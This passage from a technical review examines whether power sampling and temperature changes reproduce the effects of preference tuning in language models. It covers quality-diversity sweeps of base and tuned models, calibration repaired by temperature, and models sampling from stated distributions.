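In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue that the samplers succeed without reaching their stated target. They examined three methods and concluded that, in practice, each mostly keeps the most likely of the candidates it generates.

Talwar and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns Power-SMC, the sampler of Azizi and colleagues. It writes many candidate answers in parallel, weights them to correct for token temperature, and periodically replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues started with 64 candidates at α = 4. Within 64 tokens, the weights were so unequal that the set was equivalent to only about eight independent samples. By the end, all the candidates descended from six distinct beginnings. The likelihoods of the finished answers also hardly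 changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although a sampler that reached its target would produce likelier answers at the higher setting.

They ran Karan and Du's sampler in chains of 400 steps and found that at high α the text stopped changing much. The chain behaved like a hill climber, which accepts a rewrite whenever it is more likely than the current text and ignores the correction for how the rewrite was proposed. The evidence is weaker here because, with the proposals Karan and Du used for mathematics, the correction cannot be negligible. It cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves only the normalizers. A chain can still get stuck for other reasons, and ten rewrites per block are few for such a large space of texts.

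If these methods work by selecting likely answers, a cruder selection rule should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried two such rules. The first generates several complete answers at T = 0.25 and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The second writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them. The table shows each rule's pass@1 on MATH500 in percent.

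| | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Most likely complete answer | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Repeated selection of likely beginnings | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

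Repeated selection scored within a point of Power-SMC for all three models. On GPQA, selecting the most likely complete answer scored slightly higher than Power-SMC for all three. The gains therefore do not require accurate sampling from the power distribution. The result still supports the broader claim that these models can improve by sharpening, because the gains depend on the base model's likelihoods being a useful guide to correct answers.

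The last row gives results for the power distribution itself. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model towards it, starting from token temperature, so that training only had to add the correction for what might follow each token. The true base model collapsed into very short answers, the same failure that Mittal and colleagues saw in likelihood training. The instruct version of the same model improved and got the best score of any method, perhaps because its earlier tuning had taught it to write answers of a suitable length.

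This counts against the literal version of the third view, that tuning turns a base model into its own power distribution. For this base model, a close approximation to that distribution gives unusable answers, while reward training gives good ones. The approximate samplers work partly because they miss the short answers that the exact distribution favours. Averaging log-probability per token also avoids these short answers, but it adds a preference about length that is not in the base model's whole-answer probabilities.

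Weak sharpening may help a model even when it gets many attempts. Talwar and colleagues found that fine-tuning the Qwen instruct model towards α = 1.5 raised its pass@k at large k, whereas stronger sharpening lowered it. So a trained model that beats its starting point at large k may not have learned anything from an outside reward.

### From correctness to style and helpfulness

Tomihari and Sato's condition is that sharpening helps only where better answers are also more likely. To test it, they constructed rewards with different correlations to the model's log-likelihood and measured how power sampling changed each one. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to the reward's covariance with log-likelihood, and rewards with a negative covariance fell. They also sampled from a network with random weights. Power sampling made its answers more likely, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

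The condition often holds for school and competition mathematics, where base models have seen many worked solutions. It fails on problems where the most common answer is wrong. *Adaptive Power Sampling* shows that as α grows without limit, the outcome depends only on whether the most likely answer is correct.

For style and helpfulness, there is less reason to expect likely answers to earn high reward. A base model may continue a user's question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on web pages. If that is the likeliest continuation, sharpening would make it more common, while raters would penalize it. Helpful answers to open-ended requests also often need some length, but whole-answer likelihood favors shorter ones. However, raters' preference for familiar text would make sharpening and preference tuning more alike.

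Karan and Du provide a little direct evidence from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to 805 general requests with answers from GPT-4-turbo. Qwen2.5-7B won 7.1% of comparisons with plain sampling, 5.3% at a low token temperature and 8.6% with power sampling. The tuned Phi model won 14.8% with plain sampling, 18.2% at the low temperature and 17.7% with power sampling. Lowering the token temperature made the base model less helpful by this measure and the tuned model more helpful, although the two also differ in size and pretraining. The same low temperature improved both models on MATH500.

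Power sampling also beat GRPO on AlpacaEval for all three models, but the GRPO models had been trained on mathematics, so this comparison does not test preference tuning. A fair test would compare a base model tuned on human preferences with a sharpened version of the same base model, using the same requests. It would also need to measure variety, because a user who wants a story or a holiday idea may value several different good answers, while a mathematics problem usually needs only one.

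## Whether tuned models and cooled base models give the same quality at the same diversity

The same-curve claim requires only that the tuned and base models have equal quality at equal diversity, so researchers can test it by scoring samples, without access to either model's probabilities. A few studies have sampled both kinds of model at a range of temperatures.

### What a matched comparison needs

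Wang and colleagues found that the base Llama-3-8B model gave more varied answers and the tuned model gave better ones. The two models could therefore lie on the same curve of quality against diversity or on different curves. If quality falls as diversity rises along a curve, no point on it can be ahead of another on both measures, so results at a single temperature can refute the claim that the models share a curve only when one model is ahead on both.

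In every other case, researchers need to sweep the temperature of both models. They can cool the base model until its diversity matches the tuned model's and compare quality there, or heat the tuned model until its diversity matches the base model's. Both comparisons matter because the models can have equal quality at one level of diversity and different quality at another.

The prompt must also get the base model to attempt the task. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) asked Llama 2 7B and its tuned version 434 short questions on controversial topics, and GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The base model averaged 2.21 with no examples and 4.00 when the prompt began with three sample questions and answers. The tuned model averaged 4.78, so the three examples closed about 70% of the gap without any change to the weights. Without such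 examples, a temperature sweep would make that part of the gap look like an effect of tuning.

Answer length affects both quality and diversity, because a longer answer can contain more useful content and its length changes how much wording it shares with other answers. Both models need the same token limit and rule for where an answer ends. Otherwise, a base model that finishes a translation and then continues into unrelated text will look both more varied and worse. The comparison should also report lexical and semantic diversity separately, because tuning can raise one and lower the other.

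### A sweep on translation and summarization

A temperature sweep by Sumita and colleagues meets several of these conditions. They sampled the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The models translated Japanese texts into English and summarized news articles. Each task had 500 inputs, with ten outputs per input and a limit of 512 tokens per output. At T = 0, the researchers generated one output and copied it ten times, so diversity at that temperature is zero by construction. They scored each output automatically against a human-written reference, using COMET for translations and BERTScore for summaries.

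They summarized each curve by its hypervolume, which is measured from a reference point. Each point on the curve that beats the reference point on both diversity and quality forms the opposite corner of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Suppose the reference point has diversity 0.30 and quality 0.70, and a model reaches (0.40, 0.80) at one temperature and (0.50, 0.75) at another. Each rectangle has an area of 0.010 and they overlap by 0.005, so the hypervolume is 0.015. A setting with diversity 0.60 and quality 0.65 would add nothing, because its quality is below that of the reference point.

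The table gives the scores in thousandths, and they can be compared only within a row. The last column covers models that combine parts of the base and tuned networks. Sumita and colleagues sampled these combined models only at T = 1.

| | Base, all temperatures | Tuned, all temperatures | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical diversity** | | | |
| Llama 2, translation | 11.89 | 15.98 | 43.80 |
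| Llama 2, summarization | 2.16 | 9.64 | 25.99 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.03 |
| Qwen2.5, summarization | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| **Semantic diversity** | | | |
| Llama 2, translation | 7.12 | 7.71 | 17.61 |
| Llama 2, summarization | 2.83 | 3.34 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | 11.99 | 0.00 | 11.53 |
| Qwen2.5, summarization | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The tuned Llama 2 model scores higher than its base in all four rows, most clearly on lexical diversity in summarization. The base Qwen model scores higher than its tuned version on semantic diversity. The meaning of these scores depends on the reference point. Sumita and colleagues set it by combining the lower of the two models' diversities at T = 1 with the lower of their qualities at T = 1.

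This test makes sense for Llama 2 because, at T = 1, the base model's outputs were more varied and the tuned model's were better. The reference point therefore combines the tuned model's diversity with the base model's quality. The base model can gain area only at temperatures below 1, where its quality rises, and the tuned model only at temperatures above 1, where its diversity rises. In summarization, raising the tuned model's temperature gained far more area than lowering the base model's, at least when diversity was measured as variety in wording.

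Qwen's zeros are partly an artefact of how the reference point is set. The scores imply that the tuned model had lower quality and lower semantic diversity than its base at T = 1, so its own result became the reference point. If raising diversity always lowers quality, no other temperature can beat that result on both measures, and the tuned model must score zero. Its answers at lower temperatures might be better than the base model's at equal diversity, but the score excludes those settings.

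The two zeros for lexical diversity have a different cause and don't indicate a shared curve. The base Qwen model had higher quality at T = 1 and still scored zero, so the tuned model must have had at least as much lexical diversity, up to rounding. No temperature took either model past the reference point on both measures.

At T = 1, the base Qwen model had both higher quality and higher semantic diversity than the tuned one, so the two can't lie on the same quality-diversity curve under these conditions. The comparison was probably unfair to the tuned model because its prompts lacked chat formatting. However, the Llama 2 chat model's prompts also lacked it, and that model still did better than its base model.

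Sumita and colleagues tested the merged models against the base model and the tuned model, but didn't test those two against each other. Their 95% confidence intervals allow a rough check. On lexical diversity in summarization, the merged Llama 2 models led the base model by 23.18 to 24.47 and the tuned model by 15.89 to 16.83. These intervals are far apart, so the tuned model's lead over the base is unlikely to be due to which articles the researchers happened to sample. The intervals are also separate for semantic diversity in both Qwen tasks and, barely, for lexical diversity in Llama 2 translation. They overlap for semantic diversity in both Llama 2 tasks, so the tuned model's small leads there could be noise.

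The Llama 2 results are thus evidence against a shared quality-diversity curve when diversity is measured by wording, but they leave the question open when it is measured by meaning. The tasks also leave little room for useful variety, since a good translation has to stay close to its source. Sumita and colleagues also measured the diversity of stories and dialogue, but not their quality, because a good story need not resemble the one in the dataset.

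### Merging the two networks

Sumita and colleagues used the temperature sweeps as a baseline for the merged models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. A merged model takes its first i layers from the tuned network and the rest from the base network, with no further training. This Llama 2 model has 32 layers and the Qwen model has 28, so changing i gives 31 merged Llama 2 models and 27 merged Qwen models.

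The merged models have the highest score in seven of the eight rows. The exception is semantic diversity in Qwen translation, where the difference from the base model is within the margin of error. The difference is also within the margin of error in Qwen summarization. Part of the merged models' advantage may come from having more points, because 27 or 31 points can fill an area more completely than 11 temperatures can.

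A second comparison avoids that problem by counting the merged models that no single temperature could match on both quality and lexical diversity. For Llama 2, this was true of 30 of the 31 merged models on one task and all 31 on the other. For Qwen, it was 21 of the 27 on one task and 26 on the other. So merging the two networks produces combinations of quality and diversity that neither network can reach by changing its temperature.

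The merged Llama 2 models also provide weak evidence that tuning did more than lower the temperature, because their quality generally rose with the number of tuned layers. Lowering the temperature only rescales the network's final scores, so if tuning had done only that, combining tuned early layers with the base model's later ones should have made little difference. The evidence is weak because training could spread even a simple change across the whole network.

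Putting base layers at the bottom and tuned layers at the top gave lower lexical diversity than the reverse order at most values of i, and at some values the diversity was even lower than the tuned model's. The researchers had expected this because they hypothesized that early layers affect wording more and later layers affect meaning more.

### A sweep on open-ended requests

Wang and colleagues swept base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Olmo2-7B on instruction following, dialogue and story writing. They used each tuned model's chat format and a plain template for the base models, which removes one of the problems with the Qwen comparison. They paired 11 measures of diversity with two of quality, which gave 22 curves for each model. They call the area under a curve "coverage" and reported its average across the 22 curves.

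| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, lexical diversity | 0.098 | 0.269 |
| All tasks, semantic diversity | 0.098 | 0.104 |
| NoveltyBench only, lexical diversity | 0.142 | 0.273 |
| NoveltyBench only, semantic diversity | 0.142 | 0.128 |

The results resemble those for Llama 2. The tuned model is well ahead of the base model when diversity is measured by wording, and the two are almost level when it is measured by content. On the NoveltyBench prompts, the base model is slightly ahead on content. The tuned model's lead on wording is somewhat suspect, because part of it comes from the long, poor text that model writes at high temperatures.

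The curves may still differ even though their areas are nearly equal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which also describes these experiments, explains that the researchers scaled each graph to a square using the two models' results at T = 1, with the base model's quality set to 0 and the tuned model's set to 1. A straight line between the two results would represent a proportional trade-off and enclose an area of 0.5, so areas near 0.1 mean that both models fall well short of one.

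Two very different curves could produce such areas. The base model might lose all its extra diversity while gaining only a tenth of the tuned model's quality advantage, and the tuned model might lose all its extra quality while gaining only a tenth of the base model's diversity advantage. Both areas would then be at most 0.1, although the curves would lie in opposite corners of the square. Measuring quality at several fixed levels of diversity would rule this out, but an average area can't.

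Wang and colleagues also report each method's share of the frontier, which is the set of best trade-offs between quality and diversity that any method in the comparison achieved. On semantic diversity in NoveltyBench, the tuned model contributed 19.9% and the base model 13.2%, even though the base model had the larger area. This suggests each model is stronger in a different part of the range.

One of the two quality measures, perplexity, is also biased towards the tuned model. Perplexity is low when the scoring model assigns the text high probability, and here the tuned model did the scoring. In both sets of results, the base model's figures for lexical and semantic diversity are identical to three decimal places. That would be an odd coincidence for averages over different measures, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence.

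### Counting only the answers that are good enough

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) combine quality and diversity in one score instead of plotting one against the other. They adapted 108 programming problems so that each described the input but not what the program should do with it. A model wrote 32 programs for each problem. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. Effective semantic diversity, as they call the score, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. If 12 programs are valid and there are nine different behaviors among them, the score is 9/32, or 28%.

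They tested three Llama-3.1 models on these problems at a range of temperatures. The base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. The combined score penalized programs that didn't run. It was also poor at very low temperatures, where the models produced too many copies of the same program, and at very high ones, where too many programs didn't run.

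Shypula and colleagues compared base and tuned models across several prompts and model families. They reported the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where a value above 0.8 counts as large. In programming, the effect of preference tuning (DPO or reinforcement learning) depended on whether broken programs counted toward diversity. Tuning lowered embedding diversity, which includes them, by 2.29 and raised effective semantic diversity, which excludes them, by 1.29.

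Preference-tuned models had the higher combined score because more of their programs ran. Their valid programs were less varied than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning (d = −1.31). This check did not include base models, so it doesn't compare tuned and base models at matched quality.

For 100 creative-writing prompts, a language model rated each story's quality V and the similarity of each pair of stories. The score for a pair of stories g and g′ was

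V(g) · V(g′) · (1 − similarity)

The formula counts quality twice, which fixes how much weight it gives quality relative to variety. A model with quality 0.90 and an average difference of 0.25 between stories scores about the same as one with quality 0.54 and an average difference of 0.70. A user who wants many rough ideas might weigh quality and variety differently. The stories also confirm that wording and content should be separated, since preference tuning raised lexical diversity (d = 1.34) but greatly reduced the rated difference in content (d = −4.58).

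The separate ratings are more useful for judging the same-curve claim than the combined score. The table shows results, in percent, for prompts without examples. The Tulu 2 models start from Llama 2, and the Tulu 3 models from Llama 3.1.

| | Quality | Difference in content | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | |
| Base | 19.7 | 77.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 22.4 | 67.2 | 5.0 |
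| Tulu 2, supervised fine-tuning | 54.0 | 66.8 | 13.0 |
| Tulu 2, DPO | 64.7 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | | | |
| Base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

Each model has a single result rather than a quality-diversity curve, but some pairs happen to match closely on one of the two measures. Llama 2 Chat and the fine-tuned Tulu 2 model start from the same base and produce almost equally diverse stories, but Llama 2 Chat scores 22.4 for quality and Tulu 2 scores 54.0. Among the larger models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the fine-tuned Tulu 3 model have nearly equal quality, but Tulu 3's stories are almost twice as diverse.

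If every tuned model lay on its base model's curve, two tuned versions of one base with equal diversity would have equal quality. So at least one model in each of these pairs seems to be off the curve. This argument doesn't require sampling the base model at several temperatures, but it assumes that the prompt suited both tuned models equally well.

That assumption is doubtful. When Shypula and colleagues added two examples to the prompt, the quality of Llama 3.1 Instruct fell from 69.4% to 36.3%, while the difference between its stories rose from 29.1% to 50.0%. The 70-billion-parameter base model changed less. Its quality fell from 56.1% to 40.7%, and the difference between its stories rose from 59.9% to 67.8%. Changing the prompt can therefore alter a tuned model's quality and diversity as much as a large change in temperature might.

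The effect of a training method can also depend on temperature. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) took a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model and trained it further with four preference methods. KTO was the most factually accurate at low temperatures, while DPO gave more factual answers at high ones, so a comparison at one temperature could favour either method. Preference tuning generally reduced diversity as measured by embedding distance, but made little difference to an average of three diversity measures. Because the study started from a fine-tuned model, its results don't show where a base model's curve would lie.

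### Variety that moves inside the answer

All these diversity measures compare one answer with another. Lake and colleagues argue that such comparisons miss part of what tuning does, because a tuned model may combine in one answer what a base model spreads over several. In one of their examples, a user asks what medicine to take for a cold. One base model answer recommends a hot bath, fluids and rest, a second discusses a common painkiller, a third warns against antibiotics, and a fourth is a fragment of computer data. The tuned model's single answer covers medicines, fluids, rest and the warning about antibiotics.

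The tuned model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's on the questions about controversial topics, and almost four times as long on 50 other open-ended questions. They also overlapped more in vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two answers to the same controversial question was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 for the base model with example answers in its prompt, and 0.36 for the tuned model.

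For each of the 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues compared the tuned answer with five base answers to see whether tuning had removed anything useful. GPT-4 judged whether the tuned answer covered the content of each base answer, and how helpful each base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the tuned answer tended to be unhelpful, while helpful base answers mostly repeated what the tuned answer covered.

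They also classified the answers to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually took one side, which could change from one sample to the next. The tuned model more often presented both sides, and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, towards Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out the range of reasonable views.

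Lowering the temperature would not normally make a model present several views in one answer. Suppose a base model says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, each in a short answer. As the temperature falls, "yes" becomes more common and "no" gradually disappears. A tuned model that explains both views in every answer also gives nearly identical answers, but they still include the minority view. A diversity score based on differences between answers could be equally low for both models.

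Lake and colleagues nevertheless think that tuning adds little that the base model lacks. They prompted base models with example answers and hints about what the response should contain. For both Llama 2 and Mistral models, the resulting answers were as similar to the tuned model's answers as those were to each other. The base model can therefore write such answers in the right context. But the sharpening view requires that the base model favour those answers even without the hints, which the experiment doesn't show.

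Combining several ideas into one answer makes both quality and diversity harder to match between models. Suppose there are four good ideas for solving a problem. A base model gives one per answer, each equally often, and a tuned model gives all four in every answer. Ten samples from the base model fall into about four clusters and ten from the tuned model into one, so the usual measure makes the base model look four times as diverse. But a user who reads only one answer gets one idea from the base model and four from the tuned model.

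The tuned model would get higher quality scores in this example, since an answer with four ideas is more helpful than an answer with one. But automatic graders may also reward length for its own sake. A strict length limit would remove that advantage, but it would also remove some of the tuned answers' real content.

A fairer measure for such questions might count the different useful points in a fixed total amount of text. If a tuned answer is 11 times as long as a base answer, this measure would compare one tuned answer with 11 base answers. In the example, 11 base answers would contain 3.8 of the four ideas on average, so the two models would be almost equal in content, although the reader would have to sort through the repetition in the base answers. Neither Sumita and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues scored their sweeps this way.

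This explanation fits requests for information or advice better than other uses. Lake and colleagues left coding, rewriting and summarization out of their 50 open-ended questions. A coherent story can't contain ten alternative plots, and a program that calls a model for one random number needs the number to vary between calls. In those cases, lower diversity across samples is a real loss, so the ordinary quality–diversity curve is an appropriate measure.

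## Whether temperature undoes tuning when the answer is a single choice

When a tuned model must give one random number, or one letter in a multiple-choice test, it can't combine several answers into one. Token temperature and sequence temperature are also the same for a one-token answer, because there is only one normalization. If raising the tuned model's temperature doesn't restore the base model's probabilities here, later steps in the text can't be the cause, so tuning must have changed the order or relative strength of the model's preferences.

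With two options, temperature can adjust only the gap between their logits. Suppose the base model gives an option 60% and the tuned model gives it 90%. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, and sampling the tuned model at T = 5.4 lowers its odds to 1.5 to 1. Some temperature will nearly always work if both models favour the same option, so one such question can't refute the claim that tuning only lowered the temperature. But a second question may need a different temperature. If the base model gives its favourite option 80% there and the tuned model gives it 97%, the temperature needed is 2.5, so no single setting works for both questions and the claim fails. With three or more options, one question can be enough to refute the claim, because temperature must stretch or shrink every gap by the same factor.

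### Repairing calibration with one temperature

The case for reversibility goes back to a short experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It tested whether models were well calibrated, meaning that answers they give 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. Each question had lettered options, so each answer was a single token and no option lost probability to paraphrases of itself. Large base models were well calibrated in this format. RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but sampling them at T = 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

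If the strict claim is true, a repair at T = 2.5 implies that tuning had the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/2.5, or 0.4. The result is more persuasive because the same temperature worked on all three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that, on gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

However, good calibration doesn't show that the base model's probabilities have returned. Calibration averages over many questions, so changes on individual questions can cancel out. Suppose a base model assigns 70% to one option on each of 100 two-option questions, and that option is correct on 70 of them. Tuning could reverse the model's choice on 20 questions, correcting ten errors and introducing ten new ones. If a higher temperature then brought the tuned model's confidence back to 70%, it would be perfectly calibrated but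 would still favour a different option from the base model on those 20 questions. Kadavath and colleagues describe their test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

Later work found limits to the repair. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) fitted one temperature to a model's confidences using the correct answers. Even then, the probabilities of GPT-4 and ChatGPT were less well calibrated than the confidence levels the models stated in words. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and it improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

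A temperature that varies with the context still preserves the order of tokens at each step. The result of Xie and colleagues is therefore consistent with the looser claim that tuning keeps the base model's ranking, but not with the strict claim that tuning is equivalent to using one temperature everywhere. Their method also learns its temperatures from example answers, so it uses information that a fixed temperature lacks.

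### Sampling from a distribution stated in the prompt

A prompt can state the probabilities it wants, which gives each question its own target. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models for one outcome at a time, 200 times per target, at T = 1. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions P and Q:

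TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the model is told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but always answers A, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Averaged over five targets, the tuned model was further from the target than its base model by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows three of the targets and the average over all five. The two targets not shown are a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers. The last two rows are calculated scores for two simple strategies.

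| | 70% / 30% | 40 / 10 / 0 / 10 / 40% | 50 / 20 / 10 / 10 / 10% | Average of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Mistral, base | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, base | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Choosing evenly | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
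| Always choosing the likeliest option | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The base models did no better on average than a program that ignored the stated percentages and chose evenly among the options. Their advantage over the tuned models therefore comes largely from spreading their answers across the options, and only partly from following the request. The tuned Qwen model's scores match those of a program that always gives the most likely option.

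This makes distance from the target a poor test of whether temperature can undo tuning. A tuned model restricted to the listed options and sampled at a high enough temperature would choose almost evenly and score about as well as its base model, even if the two models preferred different options.

The tuned Mistral model ranked the options for the second target in an order that raising the temperature couldn't correct. Its distance of 0.73 from the target is possible only if it gave the first or last option in at most 27% of its answers, although the prompt specified 80%. Its most frequent answer must therefore have been one of the three middle options, and would remain the most frequent at any temperature. The base model's score doesn't show whether it ranked the options correctly, so tuning may not have caused the error.

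In other cases, the model ranks the answers correctly but makes the gaps between their probabilities far too wide. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages for A and B, it answered B in all 200. They also measured the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds between its two most likely answers. The table gives the temperature that would bring these odds to the target, assuming that the model's top two answers are also the target's top two.

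| Target for the top two answers | Log-odds in GPT-4o | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30%, of three options | 3.75 | 7 |
| 70% and 30% | 14.75 | 17 |
| 40% and 30%, of five options | more than 16 | more than 55 |
| 50% and 50% | 9.21 | no finite temperature |

Jang and colleagues used an interface that allowed temperatures up to 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B in the 70/30 case. A higher limit wouldn't solve the problem, because the four requests need very different temperatures. Sampling the whole vocabulary at T = 17 would also make irrelevant tokens likely. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o's base model, so these figures describe how a higher temperature can affect a tuned model but don't show how tuning changed it.

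GPT-4o could reproduce the stated distribution within a single reply. When the researchers asked it to write out 20 samples at once, or to give the probabilities directly, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when they asked for one sample per call. The lists came in nearly the same order each time, which suggests that the model constructed them to fit the percentages rather than drawing each entry at random.

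### Adding the tuning update by degrees

Prompt format complicates the comparison of base and tuned models. Jang and colleagues gave each base model three worked examples, while the tuned models received only the request, in their chat format. They therefore ran a second experiment in which every model received the same three-example prompt and only the weights changed. They added a fraction λ of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model:

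weights = base + λ · (tuned − base)

The base model is λ = 0, the released tuned model is λ = 1, and λ = 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. The OLMo-2 model had received only supervised fine-tuning, while the Qwen model was the full instruct version. "Top answer" is the average probability of the model's most likely option.

| λ | OLMo-2, distance from target | OLMo-2, top answer | Qwen2.5, distance from target | Qwen2.5, top answer |
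|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

With the prompt held fixed, the gap between the base and tuned Qwen models fell from 0.34 to 0.26, so nearly a quarter of the original gap came from the prompt format and the rest came from the weights. Training on more text does not seem to be enough to cause the remaining gap, since a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mostly on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

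The narrowing grows fairly smoothly with λ, much as it would if the temperature were slowly lowered. But a reward tilt of growing strength could produce the same columns, because neither column shows which option is most probable. The return to the base model at λ = 0 isn't evidence about temperature either, because subtracting the whole update restores the base weights whatever the update did.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed base and tuned weights in a similar way for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models, and measured accuracy and calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) summarizes that paper as finding that an intermediate model was often more accurate than both the base and tuned models, and recovered much of the calibration lost in tuning. Raising the temperature can't raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions scored by the model's top option, because the top option stays the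 same. If mixing improves accuracy on such questions, it must have changed which option ranked first on some of them.

This makes weight mixing more flexible than temperature, but is only indirect evidence about tuning. Some of the tests, such as mathematics problems, require long answers, where other explanations are possible. A network's output also doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so a mixture may rank options differently from the two models it combines, even where those models agree.

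### A sweep from 0.5 to 5

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, the comparison of temperature with fine-tuning mentioned earlier, asked models for numbers from named distributions, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The researchers drew 1,000 samples per prompt and discarded replies that weren't valid numbers. To measure error, they sorted the remaining samples, averaged the differences between each sample and the value expected at its position, and divided that average by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution.

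Raising the temperature helped only modestly. The error for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3, while two versions fine-tuned for this task scored 0.097 and 0.116 at T = 1. For most models, the share of valid replies held steady up to T = 1.5 and then fell sharply. At T = 3, no model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time, and at T = 5 almost no replies were valid. The error score excludes invalid replies, so the improvement at T = 3 applies to a minority of the output.

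The researchers also gave temperature an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best setting for each prompt after seeing the results. Adjusting temperature still led to a higher error than both fine-tuned versions for 10 of the 12 models. The two exceptions were among the smallest models, and one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, produced so few valid numbers that its score is unreliable.

The study's "base" models are the checkpoints before the researchers' own fine-tuning. They include Gemma-3-it and Llama-3.2-Instruct, which their developers had already tuned, so the temperature sweep doesn't test whether raising the temperature recovers the models those developers started from. The answers were also numbers of several tokens, so changing the token temperature could change how they rank by probability, which it can't do when each answer is a single letter.

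### Temperature and simulated populations

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, treating repeated samples as answers from different people. The samples then need to vary the way answers vary between people, which is more than one person's answers vary when that person is asked again.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, using associations between words and colours. They asked each of 150 simulated people twice for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. For each word, they compared the distance between one person's two colours with the distance between different people's colours. A larger gap indicates a population of individuals with more distinct associations. On this measure, human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored well below that.

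The researchers tested each model at its default temperature (0.7 to 1.0) and at 1.5 and 2.0. They also placed text before the question, such as a description of a person or an unrelated sentence. In a statistical model of the scores, the coefficient was 0.093 for temperature and 0.294 for the added text, both tiny compared with the human score.

Raising the temperature alone shouldn't produce individuality, because all 150 "people" are samples from one distribution when no description tells them apart. On average, two answers from the same person then differ as much as two answers from different people, at every temperature. The measured score can still rise because it uses absolute differences and each person gives only two answers per word. Chance differences keep the score above zero and grow as the answers spread out. The small positive effect of temperature may therefore reflect no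 individuality.

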